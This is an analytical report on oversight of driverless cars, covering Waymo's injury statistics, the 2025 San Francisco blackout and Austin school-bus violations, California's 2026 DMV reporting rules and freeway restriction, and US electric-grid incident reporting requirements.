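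Waymo's results in one city are a poor guide to its results in another. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates vary much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its percentage reduction relative to human drivers therefore depends heavily on the human crash rate in each city, and ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. In a city with safer streets than Phoenix, the same cars might reduce injury crashes by a smaller percentage.

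Some new cities would also have conditions that Waymo's record barely covers. None of the five areas in its comparison has much snow, and the published rates do not cover freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are concerned that the cars have driven only on city roads the company had mapped in advance.

Early results from a new city can also make Waymo look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet with the same crash rate as those drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The slightly worse result IIHS found in Austin deserves the same caution, and Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

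IIHS has asked NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage each month by location. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily.

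## The San Francisco blackout and the Austin school buses

In late 2025, Waymo's cars blocked emergency crews during a power cut in San Francisco and repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Waymo did not have to file a federal crash report on either. Its injury figures also leave out cars that stop in front of an ambulance without touching it or drive past a school bus while children are boarding. Most of the public evidence comes from emergency dispatchers, school bus cameras and a judge who asked Waymo for numbers.

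### Why the cars stopped at dark signals

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the area. Waymo's (2026) filed answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) state that 829 of its cars drove there at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. If the software cannot determine whether it is safe to cross, it may send a request to remote assistance, a team that advises the car from a distance. The car then waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

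The checks become a problem once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, for a total of 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 150 cars after half an hour. The next car to ask will then wait seven and a half minutes. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, added that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have had to free the cars in a particular order.

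Some signals were out by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to its depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual volume and response times lengthened. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Waymo says its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

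### What the stops did to emergency crews

Waymo logged 1,593 "stoppage events" in the area. The CPUC defines these as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of them. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED, a public broadcaster, that roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)).

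KQED and the city's transportation authority, in a hearing summary (SFCTA, 2026), both reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But there were 829 cars in the area, so the average was about two stops per car. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion or another driver's behavior, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals. The total also doesn't reflect how long the stops lasted, since a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours.

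San Francisco compiled its own figures from emergency and transit records and reported them in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes and became known as a 53-minute hold, though the agency says only that the caller was on hold for most of it. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had had to do in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

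Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way:

- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car fully blocked Grant Avenue as a fire unit was heading to a burning building. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

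The car at the substation was in the way well before 5 p.m., when Waymo says its difficulties began, though it may not have stopped because of a dark traffic signal. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

The city identified 42 robotaxi incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending the rides did not quickly clear the streets. The city thinks its count is low because its staff had more urgent work than recording incidents. It found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved a robotaxi, twice as many as Waymo knew of.

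The power cut would have caused serious disruption even without robotaxis. The 911 center took 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and most did not involve Waymo. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage.

### How the numbers became public

On January 6, 2026, CPUC judge Robert Mason emailed Waymo a list of questions that included the total number of stops. At a hearing three days later, transcribed in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said the number was a trade secret because someone could combine it with a map of the dark signals to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. Mason asked whether a bare figure, such as 75 vehicles, would also be confidential. The lawyer said yes, and Mason asked the audience not to laugh.

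Waymo published the figure on January 30, saying that it did so voluntarily and was not waiving any claim to confidentiality over its regular reports. Waymo disclosed the 829 cars in the same filing, and a competitor could probably learn more about its fleet from that number than from the number of stops. San Francisco filed its dispatch figures two weeks later.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they need to ask for help less often. These changes address the cause of the December backlog but would help less in an emergency that confused the cars in some other way. Smith noted that if the outage had taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help. The safety researcher Philip Koopman suggested in Fortune (2025) that thousands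 of robotaxis would block the roads in an earthquake.

At a city hearing on March 2, Waymo's representatives apologized and took responsibility for what one of them called "communication gaps". They would not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, or commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to the cars' software. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. But SFCTA said Waymo had declined to give the ratio of operators to cars in operation, among other details.

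### The school buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one. NHTSA learned of it from a news report and opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to check footage from its own buses, whose cameras film vehicles passing the stop arm. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. But the recordings showed Waymo cars passing buses from the first week of classes in August. By November 20 the district had counted 19 violations,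 five of them after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place.

That day Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made more thorough updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district wanted an answer by close of business. On November 24, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had complied and developed a suitable fix. On December 3, the agency sent a formal request for information.

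Waymo kept its cars running. It said that an update completed on November 17 had made them better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On December 1, another Waymo car passed an Austin bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The district repeated its request on December 4, and Waymo refused again (Community Impact, 2025). The district does not license robotaxis and could not order the company to stop.

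Waymo described the fault in a recall report dated December 10, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus and make it drive on. The later update gave priority to staying stopped.

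The recall put the defect and its cause on the public record. It did not change how any of the 3,067 recalled vehicles drove, because Waymo had already updated them all. Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on December 2, after NHTSA began its inquiries and after comparing the cars with human drivers who pass school buses illegally. The recall report does not include the figures from that comparison.

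| Period | Violations counted by the district |
|---|---|
| August to November 5 | 14 |
| After Waymo's November 5 letter, to November 20 | 5 |
| December 1 to mid-January | 4 or 5 |

The last row is uncertain because Education Week (2026) reports a total of 23 violations and School Transportation News reports 24. The rate may have fallen after the update, but the numbers are too small to tell. The district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks. At that rate, there would have been about seven in the five or so school weeks that followed, and a drop to four or five could easily be chance. A better test would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus.

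The defect behind the recall also explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the first on September 25. Even if all 12 were in Austin, seven of the district's first 19 violations remain unexplained, and some of them happened before the faulty software had reached most of the fleet.

A violation on January 12, 2026 seems to have had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

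The San Francisco cars waited too long for answers from remote assistance workers, and a car in Austin quickly received a wrong answer. In March, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for these workers varied widely. The NTSB opened its own investigation of the Austin violations on January 23, and it was still open in July.

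### Which reports would have recorded these events

| Report | Blackout stops | School-bus violations |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash report | No, unless there was an impact | No, unless there was an impact |
| California DMV reports, before April 2026 | No | No, California only |
| CPUC quarterly report | Yes, but Waymo claims confidentiality | No, California only |
| City emergency and transit records | Only what people reported | No |
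| School-bus cameras | No | Yes, on buses that have them |
| Recall report | Only if Waymo finds a safety defect | Yes, months after the first violation |

On the day the NTSB opened its Austin investigation, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl near her school, causing minor injuries. The federal order gave Waymo five days to report that collision but did not require it to report any of the Austin violations, although its own monitoring had detected a car passing a school bus as early as September 22.

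The California DMV required reports of disengagements, in which the automation fails or someone has to switch it off, only for cars with testing permits. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV knew of stuck robotaxis only through social media and the news. In its June 2026 paper, the Assembly still told legislators that the cars in the blackout "ultimately completed their trips", although Waymo had told the CPUC in January that some riders' trips could not be completed. California's new immobilization reports would have covered at most about 64 of the 1,593 stops, because they are required only for cars that someone has to retrieve or drive.

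The CPUC's quarterly report was therefore the only one that covered most of the blackout stops. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) created the requirement after robotaxis had blocked traffic, transit and emergency crews. The commission also made companies report each citation and complaint separately, with its time and place, because it reasoned that such incidents may give early warning of something more serious. But because Waymo claims confidentiality, San Francisco cannot see how long the blackout stops lasted or whether they were near fire stations. In February the city asked the commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads.

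### NHTSA's warning of July 2026

NHTSA decided in May 2026 not to collect reports of near misses under its crash-reporting order. Six weeks later, on July 8, its head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless-car developers to warn of a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The letter, NHTSA (2026), describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He told the companies to make the problem a priority and said the agency would meet with them by the end of the month and use its enforcement powers against any that failed to address significant safety concerns.

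The letter named no company or incident. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) pointed to one likely example, a Waymo car that partly blocked fire trucks heading to an apartment fire in Dallas in late May. Another Waymo had blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin on March 1.

NHTSA gave no count of these events and did not explain how it had found them, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars were getting worse at dealing with emergencies or there were more of them on the road. The letter did not require companies to report future cases, so the agency will still depend largely on fire departments, bystanders with phones and voluntary disclosure by the companies to learn of them.

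### Weighing delays and near misses against injuries prevented

At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo said that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in the city than human drivers. If that is roughly right, replacing the cars with human drivers would lead to more of these crashes. By Waymo's published rates for Austin, every million miles shifted from its cars to human drivers would bring two or three more injury crashes, while none of the school-bus violations hurt anyone. A long shutdown during school hours could have led to more injuries than it prevented, but the district had asked for a temporary one, which would probably have shifted far fewer than a million miles.

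The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, 24 violations without a collision are compatible with a collision risk as high as one in eight per violation. The true risk is probably much lower, since Waymo says the cars could still detect and avoid people as they passed the buses. But the potential victims are children crossing where the law requires traffic to stop, and a few dozen violations without a collision can't show that the risk to them is negligible.

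The blackout is harder to weigh against injuries prevented, because Waymo's injury rate doesn't include harm to a patient whose ambulance is delayed by a robotaxi blocking the street. A rule in shared software can also stop hundreds of cars on the same evening, when emergency crews are busiest, while a confused human driver blocks only one lane. San Francisco's fire department received 58% more calls than usual in the 24 hours that included the blackout. An average over millions of ordinary miles is a poor guide to such an evening, and power cuts are not especially rare. "California loses power all the time," a robotics expert at George Mason University said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

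Waymo's safety record is a good reason to keep its cars on the road, but not to withhold the time and place of each stop from a fire department. Waymo put its new alert and blackout marking in place within six weeks, without taking its cars out of service. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

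## California's 2026 rules and the Waymo freeway restriction

On April 28, 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout, the California DMV adopted new rules for automated vehicles. Under the previous rules, from 2018, the department learned little about commercial robotaxis, and it could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In November, the DMV used one of its new, narrower powers to take Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways.

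The California DMV issues three kinds of permit. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers permits for drivered testing, which requires a company's test driver in the driver's seat, and driverless testing, which does not. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers deployment permits, which allow commercial service. Companies must now earn the permits in order. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they need 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, which the state previously barred.

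### Why the DMV stopped counting disengagements

Until 2026, companies with testing permits filed a yearly report of their miles driven and disengagements, including every time a test driver had to take over for safety.

The number of disengagements depends heavily on how cautious the test drivers are. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They take over 50 times, and two of those takeovers prevent a dangerous mistake. The second tells its drivers to wait as long as they can. They take over ten times, and eight of those takeovers prevent a dangerous mistake. The second company looks five times as reliable, although its drivers had to prevent four times as many dangerous mistakes. A company can also lower its count by testing on quiet roads.

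The industry opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV agreed that the count of disengagements included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide "meaningful safety insights". The companies had an interest in ending a count that could embarrass them, but they were right that it was a weak measure of safety.

The closest replacement is a report of *system failures*, which are malfunctions that prevent the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving, including those that only degrade its performance. A company must report every system failure that leads a test driver to take over, even if a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a crash anyway. It must also explain the cause in language a non-technical person can understand.

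Companies still have to judge which takeovers qualify. If the software detects a cyclist but misjudges the gap, and the test driver brakes, the company could argue that the software made a poor decision but did not malfunction. The old rules would have covered that takeover because the driver had to brake for safety.

### What companies report now

| Report | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
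| Crash | Any crash reportable under the federal order | All |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stopped in an active traffic lane that cannot continue, and that someone must retrieve or drive | Driverless testing; deployment at Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failure | A malfunction that leads a human in the car to take over | Drivered testing; deployment at Level 3 |
| Hard braking | Sharp braking by the automation on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Both testing permits |
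| Miles | Miles each vehicle drove in automated mode | All |

Crash reports follow the federal deadlines. Other reports are due monthly for testing and quarterly for deployment. The monthly reports became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was August 26 if the DMV counts from the day it adopted them. The first quarterly reports cover July to September 2026, so it is too early to look for trends.

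The crash report uses the federal form, but a company must give the DMV the full contents, including any narrative it withholds from the public. If NHTSA withdraws its crash-reporting order, companies must still report to the state under the order's June 2025 terms. A company with no crashes, or nothing to enter in one of the other reports, must confirm this to the DMV. NHTSA stopped requiring such confirmations in 2025. The DMV can also demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash.

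An *immobilization* report gives the car's location to within about 11 meters, how many minutes it was stopped, and who moved it. It also records whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or fire station, stopped on rail tracks, or was within 50 meters of another stuck car from the same company. A fire department would find these details useful. But the definition leaves out a car that drives on by itself after waiting 40 minutes for remote assistance. Nearly all the cars that stopped in the blackout eventually drove on by themselves.

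A braking event qualifies if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The company must identify the object that the software was braking for or select "no recognized object", so the reports could show how often cars brake sharply for nothing.

Reports of hard braking would help explain rear-end crashes, which made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, according to a study cited by the California State Assembly. NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. A company must submit a year of braking data when it first applies for a deployment permit, but it doesn't have to keep reporting for its commercial service. Waymo therefore has to report hard braking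 on test drives but not on trips with paying passengers, although front-to-rear collisions are its largest source of injury crashes.

The mileage reports provide the exposure figures that the federal order lacks. Together with the immobilization reports, they will allow the DMV to calculate how often a company's cars get stuck per million miles. The mileage reports give a total for each vehicle without a breakdown by place, so they don't distinguish miles driven in downtown San Francisco from miles driven in a suburb of Los Angeles.

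Companies can mark parts of any submission as confidential, but they must justify doing so and supply a redacted version, which the state may release under its public records law.

The new rules also respond to complaints from emergency crews. Since July 1, companies have had to certify that they have enough staff on their emergency hotline to answer within 30 seconds. Within two minutes of a message from emergency officials, a company must tell its cars to leave or avoid an area, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

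### From an officer's notice to the DMV

A 2024 state law created the *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, which a police officer can issue to the company for an alleged traffic violation when a car has no driver to ticket. The State Assembly's briefing paper says police could use it from January 1, 2026, but both articles of the regulation give the date as July 1.

Suppose that on a Friday evening, a robotaxi turns through a crosswalk while people are crossing, and an officer pulls it over. The officer confirms that the automation was on and fills in a notice with the violation, date, time, place and license plate. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or hands it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If an employee takes it at 6:30 p.m., the company has until 6:30 p.m. on Monday, 72 hours later, to send it to the DMV. If the officer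 thinks the car put people at risk of injury and marks the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours, until 6:30 p.m. on Saturday.

Both periods start when the company receives the notice. The regulation doesn't specify whether that happens when the officer leaves the notice in an empty car or only when an employee finds it.

After a traffic stop, the officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department relies on the company to forward a report of its own alleged violation. The Assembly's paper adds that police have no clear way to check that the DMV has received it. However, an officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident. The Assembly's paper overlooks this requirement. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy in every case would be safer, because the DMV may never find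 out that a company has broken the rules by failing to forward a notice.

Once it has the notice, the DMV can ask for sensor data, footage of the stop and a list of similar incidents. It can restrict or suspend the permit of a company that doesn't respond. But the notice carries no fixed penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do with the notice.

Parking tickets do carry fines. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo therefore pays more in immediate penalties when one of its cars parks illegally in the city than when one runs a red light.

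A fine for moving violations would give every notice some consequence, but there is little sign that fines of this size change Waymo's behavior. Waymo received about 350 parking tickets a month in 2025 and about 630 a month in 2026, although a growing fleet may explain much of the increase. A series of notices that led the DMV to restrict a permit would cost Waymo far more. The credibility of that threat depends on how many notices police issue and how the DMV responds. The DMV does not appear to have published a count of the notices issued since July.

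### Graded sanctions

In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire truck. According to the State Assembly, the DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit but instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

The DMV can now order such a cut. It can also limit the places, types of road, weather or hours in which a company's cars drive, or require an employee on board. In more serious cases, it can still suspend or revoke the company's permit.

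The company's rights depend on how quickly the DMV acts. For a deployment permit, the procedures are as follows.

| | Ordinary order | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | After 30 days' notice | At once |
| Time to request a hearing | 10 days | 5 days |
| When the DMV must hold the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request |
| Effect of a delayed decision | The DMV must postpone the order | The order stays in force |

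The DMV can act immediately for several reasons, including misrepresentation of safety information, which was one of its grounds for suspending Cruise. Another is that a company's operations pose an *imminent hazard*, which the regulation defines as an operating condition substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before the department finishes investigating. The DMV can therefore act before anyone is hurt, and it would act too late if it waited for injuries or for enough crashes to calculate a reliable rate.

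### Waymo and the construction zones

On May 18, 2026, less than three weeks after the DMV adopted the rules, Waymo cars drove into active highway construction zones. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said restrictions and corrective actions followed. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from entering such zones, according to a TechCrunch story that KQED cites. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the November halt as Waymo's second on California freeways that year, so the first probably followed the May incidents.

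Waymo later returned to the freeways. In the second week of November, three of its cars entered a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that crews had closed for construction. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a highway patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A video of the incident went viral.

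The DMV's restriction took effect on November 11. The spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, so Waymo can't continue the same trips as tests. If those are the only permits affected, Waymo could still test on freeways with an employee at the wheel, and could use those tests to show that it had fixed the problem.

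The public learned of the restriction on November 17. Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority over the last three, so Waymo can end the pause there without its permission.

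At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. As of early December, there was no sign that the DMV had lifted the restriction, which will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

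The restriction was a reasonable use of the new power. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones in May and did so again after the company changed its software in June, so the fix was either incomplete or aimed at a different fault. Waymo's strong safety record provides little evidence about freeway driving, because its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The order also did not affect Waymo's service on city streets, where the evidence that it reduces injuries is strongest. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to suspend the whole service or ask Waymo to leave the freeways voluntarily.

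The new periodic reports would probably have missed the incidents behind the order. A car that drives between cones without hitting anything has not had a reportable crash. If it gets stuck there, the company could argue that a closed lane is not an "active travel lane", so the stop does not count as an immobilization. The system-failure reports cover only cases where a human in the car takes over, and the braking reports exclude commercial trips. An officer at the scene could have issued a notice of noncompliance. Otherwise, the DMV would have had to learn of the incidents from the highway patrol, road crews, the company or the public.

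Under the rules, a credible report from another agency or a member of the public, or one posted online, is enough for the DMV to demand information from a company. The DMV can then require the company to identify every incident of the same type, with video, locations and software versions. A report of three Waymo cars in one closure could lead the DMV to demand a list of all the closures that Waymo's cars had entered.

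### The company's rights and the road worker's

The table compares Waymo's rights under the DMV's rules with those of a hypothetical road crew worker on Highway 101 who had to jump out of the way of one of the three cars. A resident beside the freeway would have the same rights as the worker.

| | Waymo | Road worker or resident |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the restriction | Receives the order | None required |
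| Hearing on the restriction | Can request one within five days | No right to one |
| Ending the restriction | Can submit data at any time, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied | No right to see the data or to object |
| Reporting an incident | Must answer the DMV's questions | Can report it, but the DMV need not act |

If Waymo received the order on the day it took effect, its five days to request a hearing ended on November 16, the day before the restriction became public. If it asked on the last day, the DMV would have until December 7 to hold the hearing. A company with a driverless testing permit has 60 days to demand a hearing under a separate, looser procedure.

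A company has a right to a hearing, but the DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints conducts it, so the company is asking the DMV to reconsider its own decision. The regulation requires a company to show why an immediate suspension should not continue, but doesn't specify what the company must prove to overturn a restriction. A request to lift the restriction may be more useful to Waymo, because it has no deadline and depends on whether the cars have improved.

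Both the hearing and the request to lift the restriction are appeals, since the DMV must consider them and decide. The road worker's report is a complaint. It may have contributed to the restriction, but the worker can't demand a hearing if the DMV imposes no restriction or one that is too narrow.

There are good reasons to treat Waymo and the road worker differently. The order takes away permission the DMV had granted Waymo, and a company that can lose much of its business overnight needs a prompt chance to respond. Thousands of people live or work near California's freeways, and if each could demand a hearing, the department might hesitate to act quickly or be too busy to. The road worker also benefits from the rule that an immediate order stays in force while the company contests it.

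These reasons are weaker when the DMV is deciding whether to lift a restriction, because there is no emergency and the main evidence comes from the company that wants to resume driving. Road crews know how they set out cones at night, how often a closure moves and which cars have come through, and this information could reveal gaps in Waymo's tests. They can send it to the DMV, but the department can let the cars back onto the freeway without replying.

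## Electricity and other infrastructure in the United States

California's DMV can act on a report that a driverless car made a dangerous decision, even if the car hit nobody. An American power company must report attacks on its systems and large losses of service or control, but it does not have to tell any federal agency that its software made a dangerous decision. It would have to report a citywide blackout caused by a software error, but usually not an error that almost caused one.

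Federal reporting rules for electricity consist mainly of the Energy Department's form DOE-417 and two reliability standards, EOP-004 and CIP-008. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will extend cyber reporting to water, transport and other essential services, but the rule needed to put it into effect is more than a year late.

### Form DOE-417

Electric utilities, some large generators and the organizations that balance supply and demand on the grid must file DOE-417, an emergency report, if an event meets any of 27 criteria. The Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* lists the criteria in its instructions.

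| Deadline | Examples of reportable events |
|---|---|
| One hour | A cyber event that interrupts operations; an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts (MW) of demand for 15 minutes; emergency disconnection of 100 MW of customers |
| Six hours | Loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour; a physical attack or cyber event that could affect reliability |
| End of the next calendar day | A failed attempt to break into important grid computers |
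| 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | A control center's complete loss of monitoring or control for 30 minutes |

One megawatt is roughly the average demand of 800 American homes, so 300 MW is about 250,000 homes.

The criteria treat attacks and malfunctions differently. A company must report a cyber event that "could potentially impact" the grid, including near misses, but for ordinary failures it generally has to report only actual losses. The instructions define a cyber event as a disruption "caused by unauthorized access" to computers or networks, so a software error doesn't qualify, even if it causes a large outage.

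In Schedule 1 of the form, the company enters the place, the time, and the megawatts and customers affected, and ticks boxes for the cause, the impact and its response. In Schedule 2, it describes the incident in its own words, including the equipment it lost and, for a cyberattack, how the attacker got in. The company files Schedule 1 by the deadline and the complete form within 72 hours of the incident. If it fails to report, it risks a civil penalty of up to $12,531 per violation per day, less than half the maximum under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

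The department treats Schedule 1 as public, although a company reporting a cyber event can ask it to withhold the company's name and address. It keeps Schedule 2 confidential as far as public-records law allows.

The Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries* contain tables of reported events going back to 2000, with little information about causes. According to the department's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019), a control center in New Hampshire completely lost its ability to monitor or control the grid on the evening of January 12, 2019, and took more than two hours to recover. The table classifies the event as "System Operations" and shows that no customers lost power. It has no narrative, so readers cannot tell whether the cause was a software failure, a burst pipe, or something else.

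### EOP-004 and CIP-008

The two reliability standards come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces rules for the high-voltage grid. NERC is not part of the government, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies it.

EOP-004, NERC's *Event Reporting* standard, covers many of the same events as DOE-417. These include the emergency disconnection of at least 100 MW of customer demand and, in a grid emergency, the uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of demand for 15 minutes, or 200 MW for smaller companies. A company must report within 24 hours of recognizing the event or by 4 p.m. on the next business day, whichever is later. The report goes to NERC and the other organizations in the company's reporting plan, which may include a regional grid body, a government agency or the police. The company can send them a copy of DOE-417 instead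 of filling in NERC's form.

NERC's form is even less informative about causes. It has tick boxes for what happened but no field for why, and the written description is optional. The threshold for reporting customer disconnections applies whether the disconnection is "manual or automatic", and the form has no box to show which it was. The standard does not require anyone to publish the reports.

NERC can use the reports to choose events for closer study. The grid companies' cooperation is at least partly voluntary. On its *Event Analysis & Reporting* page, ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional grid bodies, encourages companies to take part after a disturbance.

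CIP-008 covers cybersecurity. An earlier version required companies to report only incidents that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018) warned that this threshold might understate the threat, and companies now have to report attempts as well. They report to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which NERC runs, and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. A company can also meet this requirement by filing DOE-417 and agreeing on the form to share it with both bodies.

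The definition of an incident again focuses on attacks. The draft definition in NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-008-6* (2018) begins with "a malicious act or suspicious event". A malfunction is not malicious, although a company might report one that looked suspicious before its engineers found the fault.

### The 2022 cyber incident law

CIRCIA will require companies in critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Companies don't have to report under the law until CISA issues a final rule. The agency's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organizations.

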